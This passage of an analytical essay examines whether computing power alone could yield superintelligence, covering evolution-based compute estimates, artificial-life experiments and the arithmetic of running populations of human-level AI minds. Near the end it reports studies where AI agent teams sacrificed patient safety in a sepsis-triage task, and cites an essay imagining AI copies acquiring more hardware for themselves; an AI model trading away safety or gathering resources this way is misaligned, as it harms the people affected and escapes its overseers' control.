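Ege Erdil, whose calculation Ahuja and Schmidt report, starts from energy. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules from the sun each year and radiates about as much back into space. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, this would pay for 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then makes four deductions:

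- one operation probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (two to three orders of magnitude);
- real physical systems are much less efficient than the limit (four to five);
- most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution (two to three);
- the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin (two).

Erdil settles on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Taking all the smallest deductions would give 10⁴⁶, and taking all the largest would give 10⁴³.

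Ahuja and Schmidt keep the energy budget but convert it to computation at the efficiency of a human being. People probably get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average, since about half of all sunlight never reaches the ground. This conversion should therefore overestimate the total, as an upper bound requires. Based on the calories people eat, the upper bound is 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP and the best guess is 2 × 10³⁷. Based only on the energy the brain consumes, the figures are 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 9 × 10³⁷.

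These figures are hard to reproduce. The energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10³³ joules. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on about 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so that budget would allow 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about three million times Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound. Counting the 100 watts that the whole body uses still gives 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt must have made large further deductions, or a mistake, and the text of their draft doesn't explain the difference. It is therefore doubtful that 2 × 10⁴⁰ improves on Cotra's figure.

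| What the estimate covers | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Energy budget at human efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ as an upper bound |
| Nervous systems, with nematodes as the average (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Nervous systems, from simple to detailed models (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Energy budget with rough deductions (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| Every molecule, at one operation per atom per second (*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*) | 10⁶⁰ |

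### What an engineer could save

Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, and much of it did nothing toward that end. Shulman and Bostrom give several examples. Selection often works against larger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Where animals die young, learning has little benefit. Much selection acts on parasites and immune systems as they continually adapt to each other. The same lethal mutations keep occurring, since past failures do not make them less likely. Evolution also gets stuck on designs that no small change can improve, where a human designer would notice the problem and try something else.

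An engineer could select for intelligence alone, using a series of increasingly hard tests. A short test might also replace the simulation of an animal's whole life. Shulman and Bostrom think these shortcuts would save many orders of magnitude of computing power, but they cannot say how many: "the efficiency savings could be 5 or 10 or 25".

That range of savings is too wide to settle the question. If the savings were 25 orders of magnitude, the lowest total in the corrected range would fall to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a graphics card performing 10¹² FLOP/s would finish in about nine hours, and the highest would fall to about fifteen times the computation that went into GPT-4. With savings of only five orders of magnitude, even the lowest total would be about 10³⁶ FLOP, more than ten billion times the computation for GPT-4. Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubt that the savings would be large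 enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

Other factors make evolution harder to repeat. Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt cite, points out that evolution searched among a huge variety of brain designs. Brains have complicated feedback connections and can change their structure during life, and nobody knows how to specify a space of programs that includes all such designs. If an engineer searches a space that contains no good design, extra computing power won't help.

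### Was evolution lucky?

All these estimates are for a single run of evolution on a planet where it produced intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves easily, through a smooth path of small improvements from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce it. In the other, intelligence is hard to evolve, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did.

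This is an observation selection effect, the bias that arises because observers can exist only where conditions allowed them to. If intelligence is hard in this sense, repeating evolution once would almost certainly fail, and no computer that fits in the universe could repeat it often enough to succeed. So premise 2, which both arguments need, does not follow from the fact that humans exist.

There are two main theories of how much the fact should count, and Shulman and Bostrom introduce them with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

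Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all the people in the story. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is certain if the coin landed heads but has only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so seeing one raises the probability of heads to 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as a reason to favor possibilities in which more people like you exist. Tails then starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, and seeing a low room number makes them equally likely.

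The two theories disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under self-sampling, with all evolved intelligent beings as the group, our existence is no evidence either way. Under self-indication, it favors the view that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because there would then be that many more planets with people like us. Even if other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as likely that intelligence is hard to evolve, the conclusion would barely change.

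Self-indication favors a middle level of difficulty for the evolution of intelligence, still far from 10¹⁰⁰⁰, rather than the easiest possible. If intelligence appeared quickly everywhere, few civilizations would find, as we do, that theirs took billions of years, and others might have colonized the Earth first. But self-indication also has consequences that many people find absurd. Anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom accept that such strong conclusions from so little evidence may be a reason to reject the assumption. A guarantee of superintelligence should not depend on it.

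### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under self-sampling, biological evidence matters a great deal, because the selection effect explains why every step toward human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not why similar abilities appeared in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Yet octopuses, crows and elephants all have complex learning and memory, and all use tools. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food, without any training.

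This makes it unlikely that the path from the first nervous systems to a crow's brain involved extraordinary luck, but it leaves some gaps:

- The luck may have come earlier. Nervous systems evolved only once, and the common ancestor may have had some obscure feature that all the later brains depended on. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use the same family of proteins, which was already present in the ancestor.
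- Octopus and crow brains may work in a way that does not scale up, much as a chess program does not turn into a general intelligence.
- Only one line has reached the human level. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to get there may prevent the others from following, as humans have driven all their closest relatives to extinction.

### What the timing shows

Intelligence took over four billion years to evolve on Earth, and the sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter took this as a sign that intelligence is rare. In advance, the typical time for intelligence to evolve could have been almost anything. If it were much shorter than four billion years, we would expect to have appeared earlier. It would be a coincidence if it matched the life of the sun. The remaining possibility is that it is much longer than planets stay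 habitable, and that intelligence never evolves on almost all of them.

The timing also limits the number of lucky steps. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If we look only at the rare attempts that succeed, the three hardest locks each take about a quarter of an hour, and about the same amount of time is left at the end. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as the other hard locks in those attempts. So if a lot of time is left at the end, there were few hard locks.

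In evolution, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that complete them within a habitable period t₀, the share that do so by time t is therefore (t/t₀)ⁿ. The Earth has used about 4.4 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years, or 80%. The share of successful planets that would be as early as ours is about half with three hard steps, 21% with seven (Hanson's figure), about 1% with twenty, and about two in ten billion with a hundred. Evolution is therefore very unlikely to have needed hundreds of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one is likely in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

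But this limits only the number of hard steps, and a single step could still have odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The implications for AI depend on which step it was. An engineer could ignore an improbable origin of life, because computers don't need cells, but would have to reproduce an improbable development in neurons. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-sampling gives premise 2 perhaps moderate support, most of it for the period after nervous systems appeared.

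Erdil has tried to estimate how large a correction for luck is needed. In Hanson's model of expanding alien civilizations, about one planet in 10²⁰ produces such a civilization, after some three to twelve hard steps. If the odds grow as tⁿ, where t is time and n is the number of hard steps, improving them by a factor of 10²⁰ takes 10^(20/n) times as long, or about 2,000 times for six steps and five million times for three. Erdil puts the correction at no more than about six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's anchor to 10⁴⁷ at most. If everything important happened in the last ten million years, no correction is necessary. The estimate depends entirely on Hanson's model, however, and with a single hard step the same formula gives a factor of 10²⁰.

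### Whether any of the figures is an upper bound

None of these figures is an upper limit on the computation that human-level AI could require, though people often treat the evolution anchor as one. Cotra's 10⁴¹ is a central estimate of what nervous systems did, and it includes almost nothing for the environment or for luck. Estimates for the human brain alone range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and scientists know far less about the average ancestor's brain. Erdil's 10⁴⁵ has a firmer basis in physics, but its deductions are guesses. It is also a limit on what happened on Earth, and simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. The molecular figure of 10⁶⁰ is too low for a real molecular simulation, though it is probably far more than an engineer would need.

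The figure of 10⁴¹ is more reasonable as a loose upper limit on the computing power needed to build AI by whichever method requires the least. Several commenters on Sempere's post use it this way and would accept a figure six orders of magnitude higher, because they expect some other method to succeed much earlier. But they base that expectation on their view of machine learning, and the history of life provides little evidence for it.

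By these figures, repeating evolution would take far more computation than simulating a population. A computer just fast enough to simulate everyone now alive would need about three million years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP if Bostrom's highest estimate of its speed is right. If his lowest is right, it would need about three billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. Bostrom's planet-sized computer would take a tenth of a second, but it would need some thirty billion years for the molecular version. To repeat evolution within a year on a machine that can simulate humanity, an engineer would have to reduce the computation required by six to ten orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom's guesses allow for savings that large, but they had no way to show that such savings are possible.

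## Experiments with evolving populations in computers

Researchers have run simulated evolution for more than thirty years, and no run has come close to human-level intelligence. Most populations changed quickly at first and then stopped producing anything new. Evolution that avoids this is called open-ended. Channon's *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* gives a loose definition that the field nearly agrees on, in which an open-ended system keeps producing novel organisms and never settles into a state "beyond which nothing fundamentally new occurs". Some definitions also require the most complex organisms to become more complex over time, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that there is still no full consensus. If simulated evolution always stalls early, more computing power would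 only prolong the stall, so the evolutionary reading of the first premise depends on why the runs stall.

### Competition without a goal

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program by hand. It had 80 instructions, drawn from a set of 32, and could only copy itself. Copying errors and random bit flips produced variants. The memory held 60,000 instructions, and once it was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs to make room. Nobody scored the programs, so a program could succeed only by leaving more copies.

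Several kinds of program evolved that Ray had not designed. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. In one case, a single flipped bit caused a program to treat its middle as its end, so its offspring had only 45 instructions and no copying code, but they could still reproduce by running a neighbor's. Programs of 79 instructions then evolved some resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite got around it. Hyper-parasites evolved later, captured the parasites' processor time and drove them to extinction. The hyper-parasites' descendants included programs that could reproduce only in groups, and 27-instruction cheaters that exploited the groups.

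The longest runs lasted 2.86 billion instructions, or about two days on the larger machines Ray used. When size gave no advantage, most programs stayed near 80 instructions long until between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions had been executed. Within another million or two, programs 400 to 800 instructions long took over, and Ray saw no further shift in size.

The programs did not become more complex as they grew longer, however. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured a program's complexity by estimating how many of its instructions affect its interactions with other programs. Over a run of six billion instructions, program length grew from 80 to 526 instructions. But a program from the very start of the run scored 70 for complexity, the highest of the 26 types Standish analyzed, and the last type to appear scored 26. The usual explanation is that the programs quickly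 adapt to a simple environment and exhaust its possibilities. Ray's team later tried to provide a richer environment by moving Tierra onto the internet, but had not achieved growing complexity when Standish wrote.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

Avida is a similar system in which the experimenter can also reward programs for solving problems. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complicated ability evolves. Each population held 3,600 programs, all descended from a 50-instruction ancestor that could only copy itself. A program that performed one of nine logic functions ran faster, by a factor of 2 for the simplest and 32 for the hardest. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available was NAND, and EQU needs at least five NANDs, combined correctly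 with many other instructions.

| What the experimenters rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

All fifty populations with no reward for simpler functions failed, even though they tested more genotypes than the populations with those rewards, an average of about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million. Success may still have been possible, since a success rate of 5% would produce fifty failures in a row about one time in thirteen. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length alone, so blind search was unlikely to succeed. The populations needed some intermediate rewards, although no particular one was essential.

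The successful lineages took 51 to 721 mutational steps to reach EQU, and some of the steps were harmful. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the mutation just before EQU cut the program's fitness by more than half. When they reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. An engineer who tried to save computing power by discarding every variant that did worse than its parent would have lost this lineage.

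Avida also had a built-in limit. The nine functions included every logic operation on one or two inputs, apart from repeating an input. A program that performed all nine could gain only by copying itself more efficiently. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions, and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer about biology, but it creates a practical problem for anyone who wants to evolve a superintelligence. Shulman and Bostrom hoped that an engineer could select for intelligence with a series of increasingly hard tests, but nobody knows which series would lead to superintelligence.

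### Opponents that keep improving

Competition can supply some of the tests. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders scored +1 if all of them stayed out of sight and −1 if the seekers saw any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The agents improved through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that adjusts a neural network after each batch of games, rather than through mutation. The experiment is still relevant to evolution because each team's progress gave the other a new problem.

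The hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the boxes with ramps. The hiders then locked the ramps out of reach. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, so the hiders locked the boxes too. Counting the simple chasing at the start, this makes six stages. Some of the strategies surprised the researchers, who had not known that their simulator allowed them. No seventh stage followed, and the researchers thought the game as built was unlikely to produce one.

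More computing power helped the agents get through the stages. According to OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, agents trained with the two smallest batch sizes never reached the fourth stage in their allotted games, while larger batches greatly shortened the training time. The resulting skills were narrow. On new tasks, the agents often did slightly better than untrained ones, but they could not easily apply their box-moving skills to anything else.

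### Where the variation comes from

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that could already copy itself, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random code. Its "soup" held 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, written in BFF, a language in which ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two random programs, ran the result as a single program that could overwrite itself, and split it in two again. The experiment did not reward any behavior. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

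How readily self-replicators appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest self-replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version. When they put one into the soup by hand, its copies often took over, so the difficulty was finding the first one. If only one 25-byte string worked, a random draw would produce it about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. Many variants probably work, but each additional byte that has to be exactly right makes a random draw 256 times less likely to succeed.

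Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, since takeovers were about as common without random mutation. A follow-up with two of the same authors revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector for the first self-replicator, which may appear long before a takeover or die out without one. They then compared the soup with simply drawing programs at random:

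| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| The BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. With this small hint, random drawing needed about 53 times fewer programs than the soup. Knierim and colleagues give a factor of 25, apparently because they counted interactions, each of which tests two programs. They still found that self-replicators need interaction to spread, but they no longer consider interaction an unusually good way of finding them.

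Two rows of the table differ only in how often the random draw picks an instruction, and that difference made the search 64 times faster. Shulman and Bostrom hoped for computational savings of this kind. But Knierim and colleagues knew what a self-replicator in BFF looks like, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the programs that would produce general intelligence.

### Larger populations and larger brains

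Geb, the system that Channon studied, is a two-dimensional world of agents with small neural networks. The agents fight, flee, follow and mimic one another, and nobody scores them. Researchers distinguish useful novelty from other change in such a system by comparing it with a shadow copy in which survival is random. They count only the genes that persist longer than chance would explain. Geb was the first artificial system to qualify as open-ended by this type of measure, and the only one to pass a stricter version.

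Channon tested whether raising the limits on population and on neurons per agent would make the agents in Geb more complex. Channon measured an agent's complexity by counting the different genes involved in building its neural network. The population limit, set by the size of the world, ranged from 100 to 6,400 agents, and the neuron limit ranged from 20 to 160 per agent. Channon ran every combination 20 times, with running times measured in years.

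Raising only one limit made complexity level off. Raising both together kept it growing, but only with the logarithm of the lower limit, so each doubling added about the same amount. This is probably the most direct test so far of whether more computing power keeps evolution going, although it measured complexity, which is not quite the same as novelty. More power did keep evolution going, but slowly, and only when it went to both the population and the individual.

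In *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) call faster growth than this the most significant of five challenges for the field. One idea is to build systems that become better at evolving, or that go through major transitions, as life on Earth did when single cells combined into larger organisms. *Genesis* (2026) introduces a platform for finding out which components keep evolution going when no fitness function guides it, a question still open 35 years after Tierra.

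### Mutations proposed by a language model

In 2025, two prominent systems used a language model in place of random mutation. For one of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, people supply a starting program and an automatic test. The company's Gemini models propose changes to the program, the test scores the results, and the better versions are used in the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969.

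The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including mediocre ones, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later, much as a harmful mutation led to EQU in Avida. With the same language model throughout, changes to the surrounding code raised the agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, from 20% to 50%.

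Systems of this kind can benefit from extra computation. In an experiment in *Position* (2026), one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly proposed improvements for a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance rose with each increase in computation, while a competing method soon leveled off. Larger models also proposed better changes, and smaller ones more often misjudged why an attempt had failed. These gains were on set tasks, so they provide little evidence about how long novelty would last. Plateaus also still occur. *ExpEvolve* (2026), another method for evolving programs, includes a routine that explores more at random when the best score stops improving, until progress resumes.

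None of this shows that blind evolution is enough. A language model learns from human writing and code, so its proposals draw on what biological evolution and human culture have already produced. If a search runs 64 times faster when half the bytes are instructions, a model trained on most of the world's published software should help far more. People also wrote the tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had its intelligence from the start. The results are better evidence for the overtaking reading, which doesn't require anyone to repeat evolution.

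### The gap in scale

The failures of blind evolution are also weak evidence, because the experiments were tiny. Each Avida run executed about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ simulated instructions (100,000 × 30 × 3,600). Even if each instruction took a thousand operations on the real computer, the total would be about 10¹³, 28 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Trust, but Verify* (2026) adds that digital evolution often gets fast generations by keeping populations small. New accelerator chips may allow much larger populations, but the chips have so little memory that even recording what the population is doing becomes hard.

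An early stall doesn't prove that evolution has stopped for good. By the dates Ray gives, cells are at least 3.6 billion years old, but most major groups of animals appeared only about 600 million years ago. Anyone watching the first few billion years might have concluded that evolution on Earth would produce nothing more that was new. Some Tierra runs likewise changed little for more than a billion instructions before larger programs suddenly took over.

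On the other hand, the results of a larger run could still be disappointing. Suppose Geb's logarithmic trend continued indefinitely. Doubling both the population and the number of neurons requires about four times as much computation for each moment of the simulation, so 28 more orders of magnitude of computing power would allow about 46 such doublings, each adding the same modest amount of complexity. This is only an illustration, since Channon's neuron limits covered just three doublings. Complexity seems to have grown much more in the history of life on Earth. But Standish points out that this history, unlike artificial systems, is subject to an observation selection effect.

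## Running many human-level minds at once: arithmetic and trials

On the collective reading of the first premise, a large enough population of human-level minds is itself a superintelligence. This reading does not require evolution to succeed in a computer. The hardware for such a population may already exist. By a common estimate of how much computation a brain performs, about 1% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could supply the working time that one demanding definition of superintelligence requires. It is much less clear that the minds would work together well enough to use that time.

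### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do about a thousand years of thinking in a nine-hour working day. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

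More computing power fairly directly allows a mind to run faster, and allows more copies of it to run at once. It is less clear how more computing power would improve the quality of the mind's thinking. A thousand chimpanzees working together would not discover calculus, and there may be ideas that a million human-level minds would also miss. Bostrom nevertheless thought that a superintelligence based on any one of speed, numbers or quality could eventually build the other two kinds.

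Genewein and colleagues judge a system by its performance, whatever its form. By their definition, one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, which are separately running copies of an AI. They imagine millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, and find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. This is probably the best case for counting a collective as a superintelligence, although it relies on speed as well as numbers.

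### How much computing power a population needs

The largest population anyone has costed is everyone who has ever lived. Bostrom assumed 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds in a year and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. With the lowest figure for the brain, this gives

10¹¹ × 50 × (3 × 10⁷) × 10¹⁴ = 1.5 × 10³⁴ operations,

and with the highest it gives 1.5 × 10³⁷. The version he published in 2003 has 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is more than ten times too low. The range of 10³² to 10³⁵ in Bostrom's draft of 2001 is lower still, because the draft also counts only 3 million seconds in a year. His conclusion survives the correction, since his planet-sized computer would finish even the larger total in about 15 millionths of a second.

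A superintelligence might need far fewer minds. To pass the test of Genewein and colleagues, they would have to do ten years' work by tens of thousands of experts in about a tenth of the time. Take 30,000 experts. If the work divides perfectly, 300,000 equally good minds could do it in one year. At Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the population needs

300,000 × 10¹⁵ = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The world's AI chips can already do much more than this. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (Nvidia AI chips) by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of these were probably running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100's speed as about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so the running chips had a combined peak speed of about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. The 300,000 minds would occupy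 the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, while OpenAI alone could use roughly 1.7 million.

The result depends heavily on how much computation a mind takes:

| FLOP/s per mind | Share of the chips running at the end of 2025 that 300,000 minds would need | Minds that all those chips could run | Years until the chips could run 8 billion minds, if the stock tripled every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.1% | 320 million | 3 |
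| 10¹⁵ | 1% | 32 million | 5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 95% | 320,000 | 9 |

The stock did roughly triple in 2025, but Epoch AI doubts this growth can last more than a few years unless AI transforms the economy, because companies already spend close to a trillion dollars a year on chips and data centers. The table also uses peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. But software can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so about 70,000 minds might work as many hours as 300,000 experts.

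Better algorithms would enlarge the population further. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold each year for ten more years, developers could run more instances than there are people for each one they can run today. Even if spending on hardware stopped growing, they expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a billion-dollar project would cost just under $1,000 within a decade. They add that the population could be smaller than this because more advanced systems may each need much more computation, and developers may use the new capacity for research instead of running copies.

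The essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* gets its several hundred million copies from the hardware that trains the first human-level AI. It assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP, which is about what all the chips running at the end of 2025 could perform in a year at peak speed, and that running the finished system takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The same hardware could then supply

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time.

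That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google. At Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, the number falls to about 30 million, still a hundred times the 300,000 in the example above. The population is so large because training a system takes far more computation than running it. If someone found a way to train a human-level system with a thousandth of the computation, the training hardware could run only a thousandth as many copies. The essay treats the first population as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware or find ways to run on less of it.

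### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures measure the computing power needed to run a mind, once somebody has the program. A computer that performs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s helps find that program only if a search or training method works at that scale. The collective reading therefore changes the first premise from "enough computing power guarantees a superintelligence" to "enough computing power, together with a human-level AI, guarantees one". The ability of each mind also matters, because 300,000 people of average ability would not make a research field. But Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to exceed humans at many tasks, which would narrow the gap between average ability and what research requires.

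The other large assumption is that the work divides perfectly. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, and extra workers do nothing to shorten them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, N times as many workers will finish the whole job

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

times as fast. As N grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s but never exceeds it.

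In the test that Genewein and colleagues propose, s is the share of the ten years that a larger workforce could not shorten:

| Share that cannot be divided | Speed-up with ten times as many workers | Limit with any number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | none |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

The test requires a tenfold speed-up, from ten years to one. If 5% of the work cannot be divided, this would take 19 times the original workforce, or 570,000 minds. If 10% cannot be divided, no finite number of minds is enough, because that part alone takes the whole year and leaves no time for the rest.

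Faster minds can shorten some of these steps. A mind that thinks ten times as fast can finish a hundred-stage mathematical argument in a tenth of the time, even if each stage depends on the one before. Faster thinking would shorten a clinical trial or the construction of a chip factory much less. A population of human-level minds might therefore meet the test in mathematics long before it did in medicine, but the definition requires superhuman ability in virtually all fields.

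### Copies compared with colleagues

A population of copies would have some advantages over a human organization. Developers could train one specialist and then copy it, memories included, as often as they needed. Copies could share what they learn in far more detail than people can. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management.

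Human groups also benefit from the differences between their members, and whether a group of near-identical AI systems can gain as much from working together is an open question. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found one way in which similarity can hurt. Each of their AI agents had a job to complete on one of two servers, and the agents could not talk to one another. In one test, nine jobs remained for the final round. Server A, which had just recovered from a failure, could complete six of them and server B could complete two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

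min(m, 6) + min(b, 2),

so the group could complete eight, for example by sending seven jobs to A and two to B.

The researchers told the agents how A could recover and showed them a record of a successful job there. In all 24 runs with the model Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents then chose A, so six jobs were completed and B went unused. Any agent that switched to B would have raised its chance of success from two thirds to certainty, but the agents had identical instructions and information, with no indication of which one should switch. All five models in the study left some capacity unused. For two of the models, giving each agent a different number, with no instruction on how to use it, spread the requests out and raised the number of completed jobs. Such differences are very easy to add, so the problem looks solvable once a developer notices it.

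### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, a large population of agents solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a problem about fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, all powered by an unreleased model. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The proof took 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to put it into a form that a computer could check.

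The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) while working on this problem. That is about 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Credit for the result is disputed because OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumors that turned out to be about unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says it did not see that work.

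People made some of the important decisions. OpenAI's researchers started agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and on some easier problems. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they asked some groups to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded.

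The result shows that thousands of agents can work on one piece of research and produce something no human had managed. It is weaker evidence that they succeeded because there were so many of them, because OpenAI reported no comparison with a smaller group on the same problem and replaced the model with a better-trained version during the work. Mathematics also suits a large population of agents unusually well, since they can try many approaches at once, one success is enough, and a computer can check it.

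The trial was also much smaller than the test for superintelligence. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours did 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years of full-time human work. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years would do 300,000 years of work, nearly 700 times as much. This comparison is only rough, because an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a mathematician's.

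### Teams that do worse than one agent

Smaller experiments have compared teams directly with single agents, and the teams often did worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same programming tasks to one agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all using the same underlying model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide what to give up.

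Teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models therefore did not reliably have smaller gaps, and a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other.

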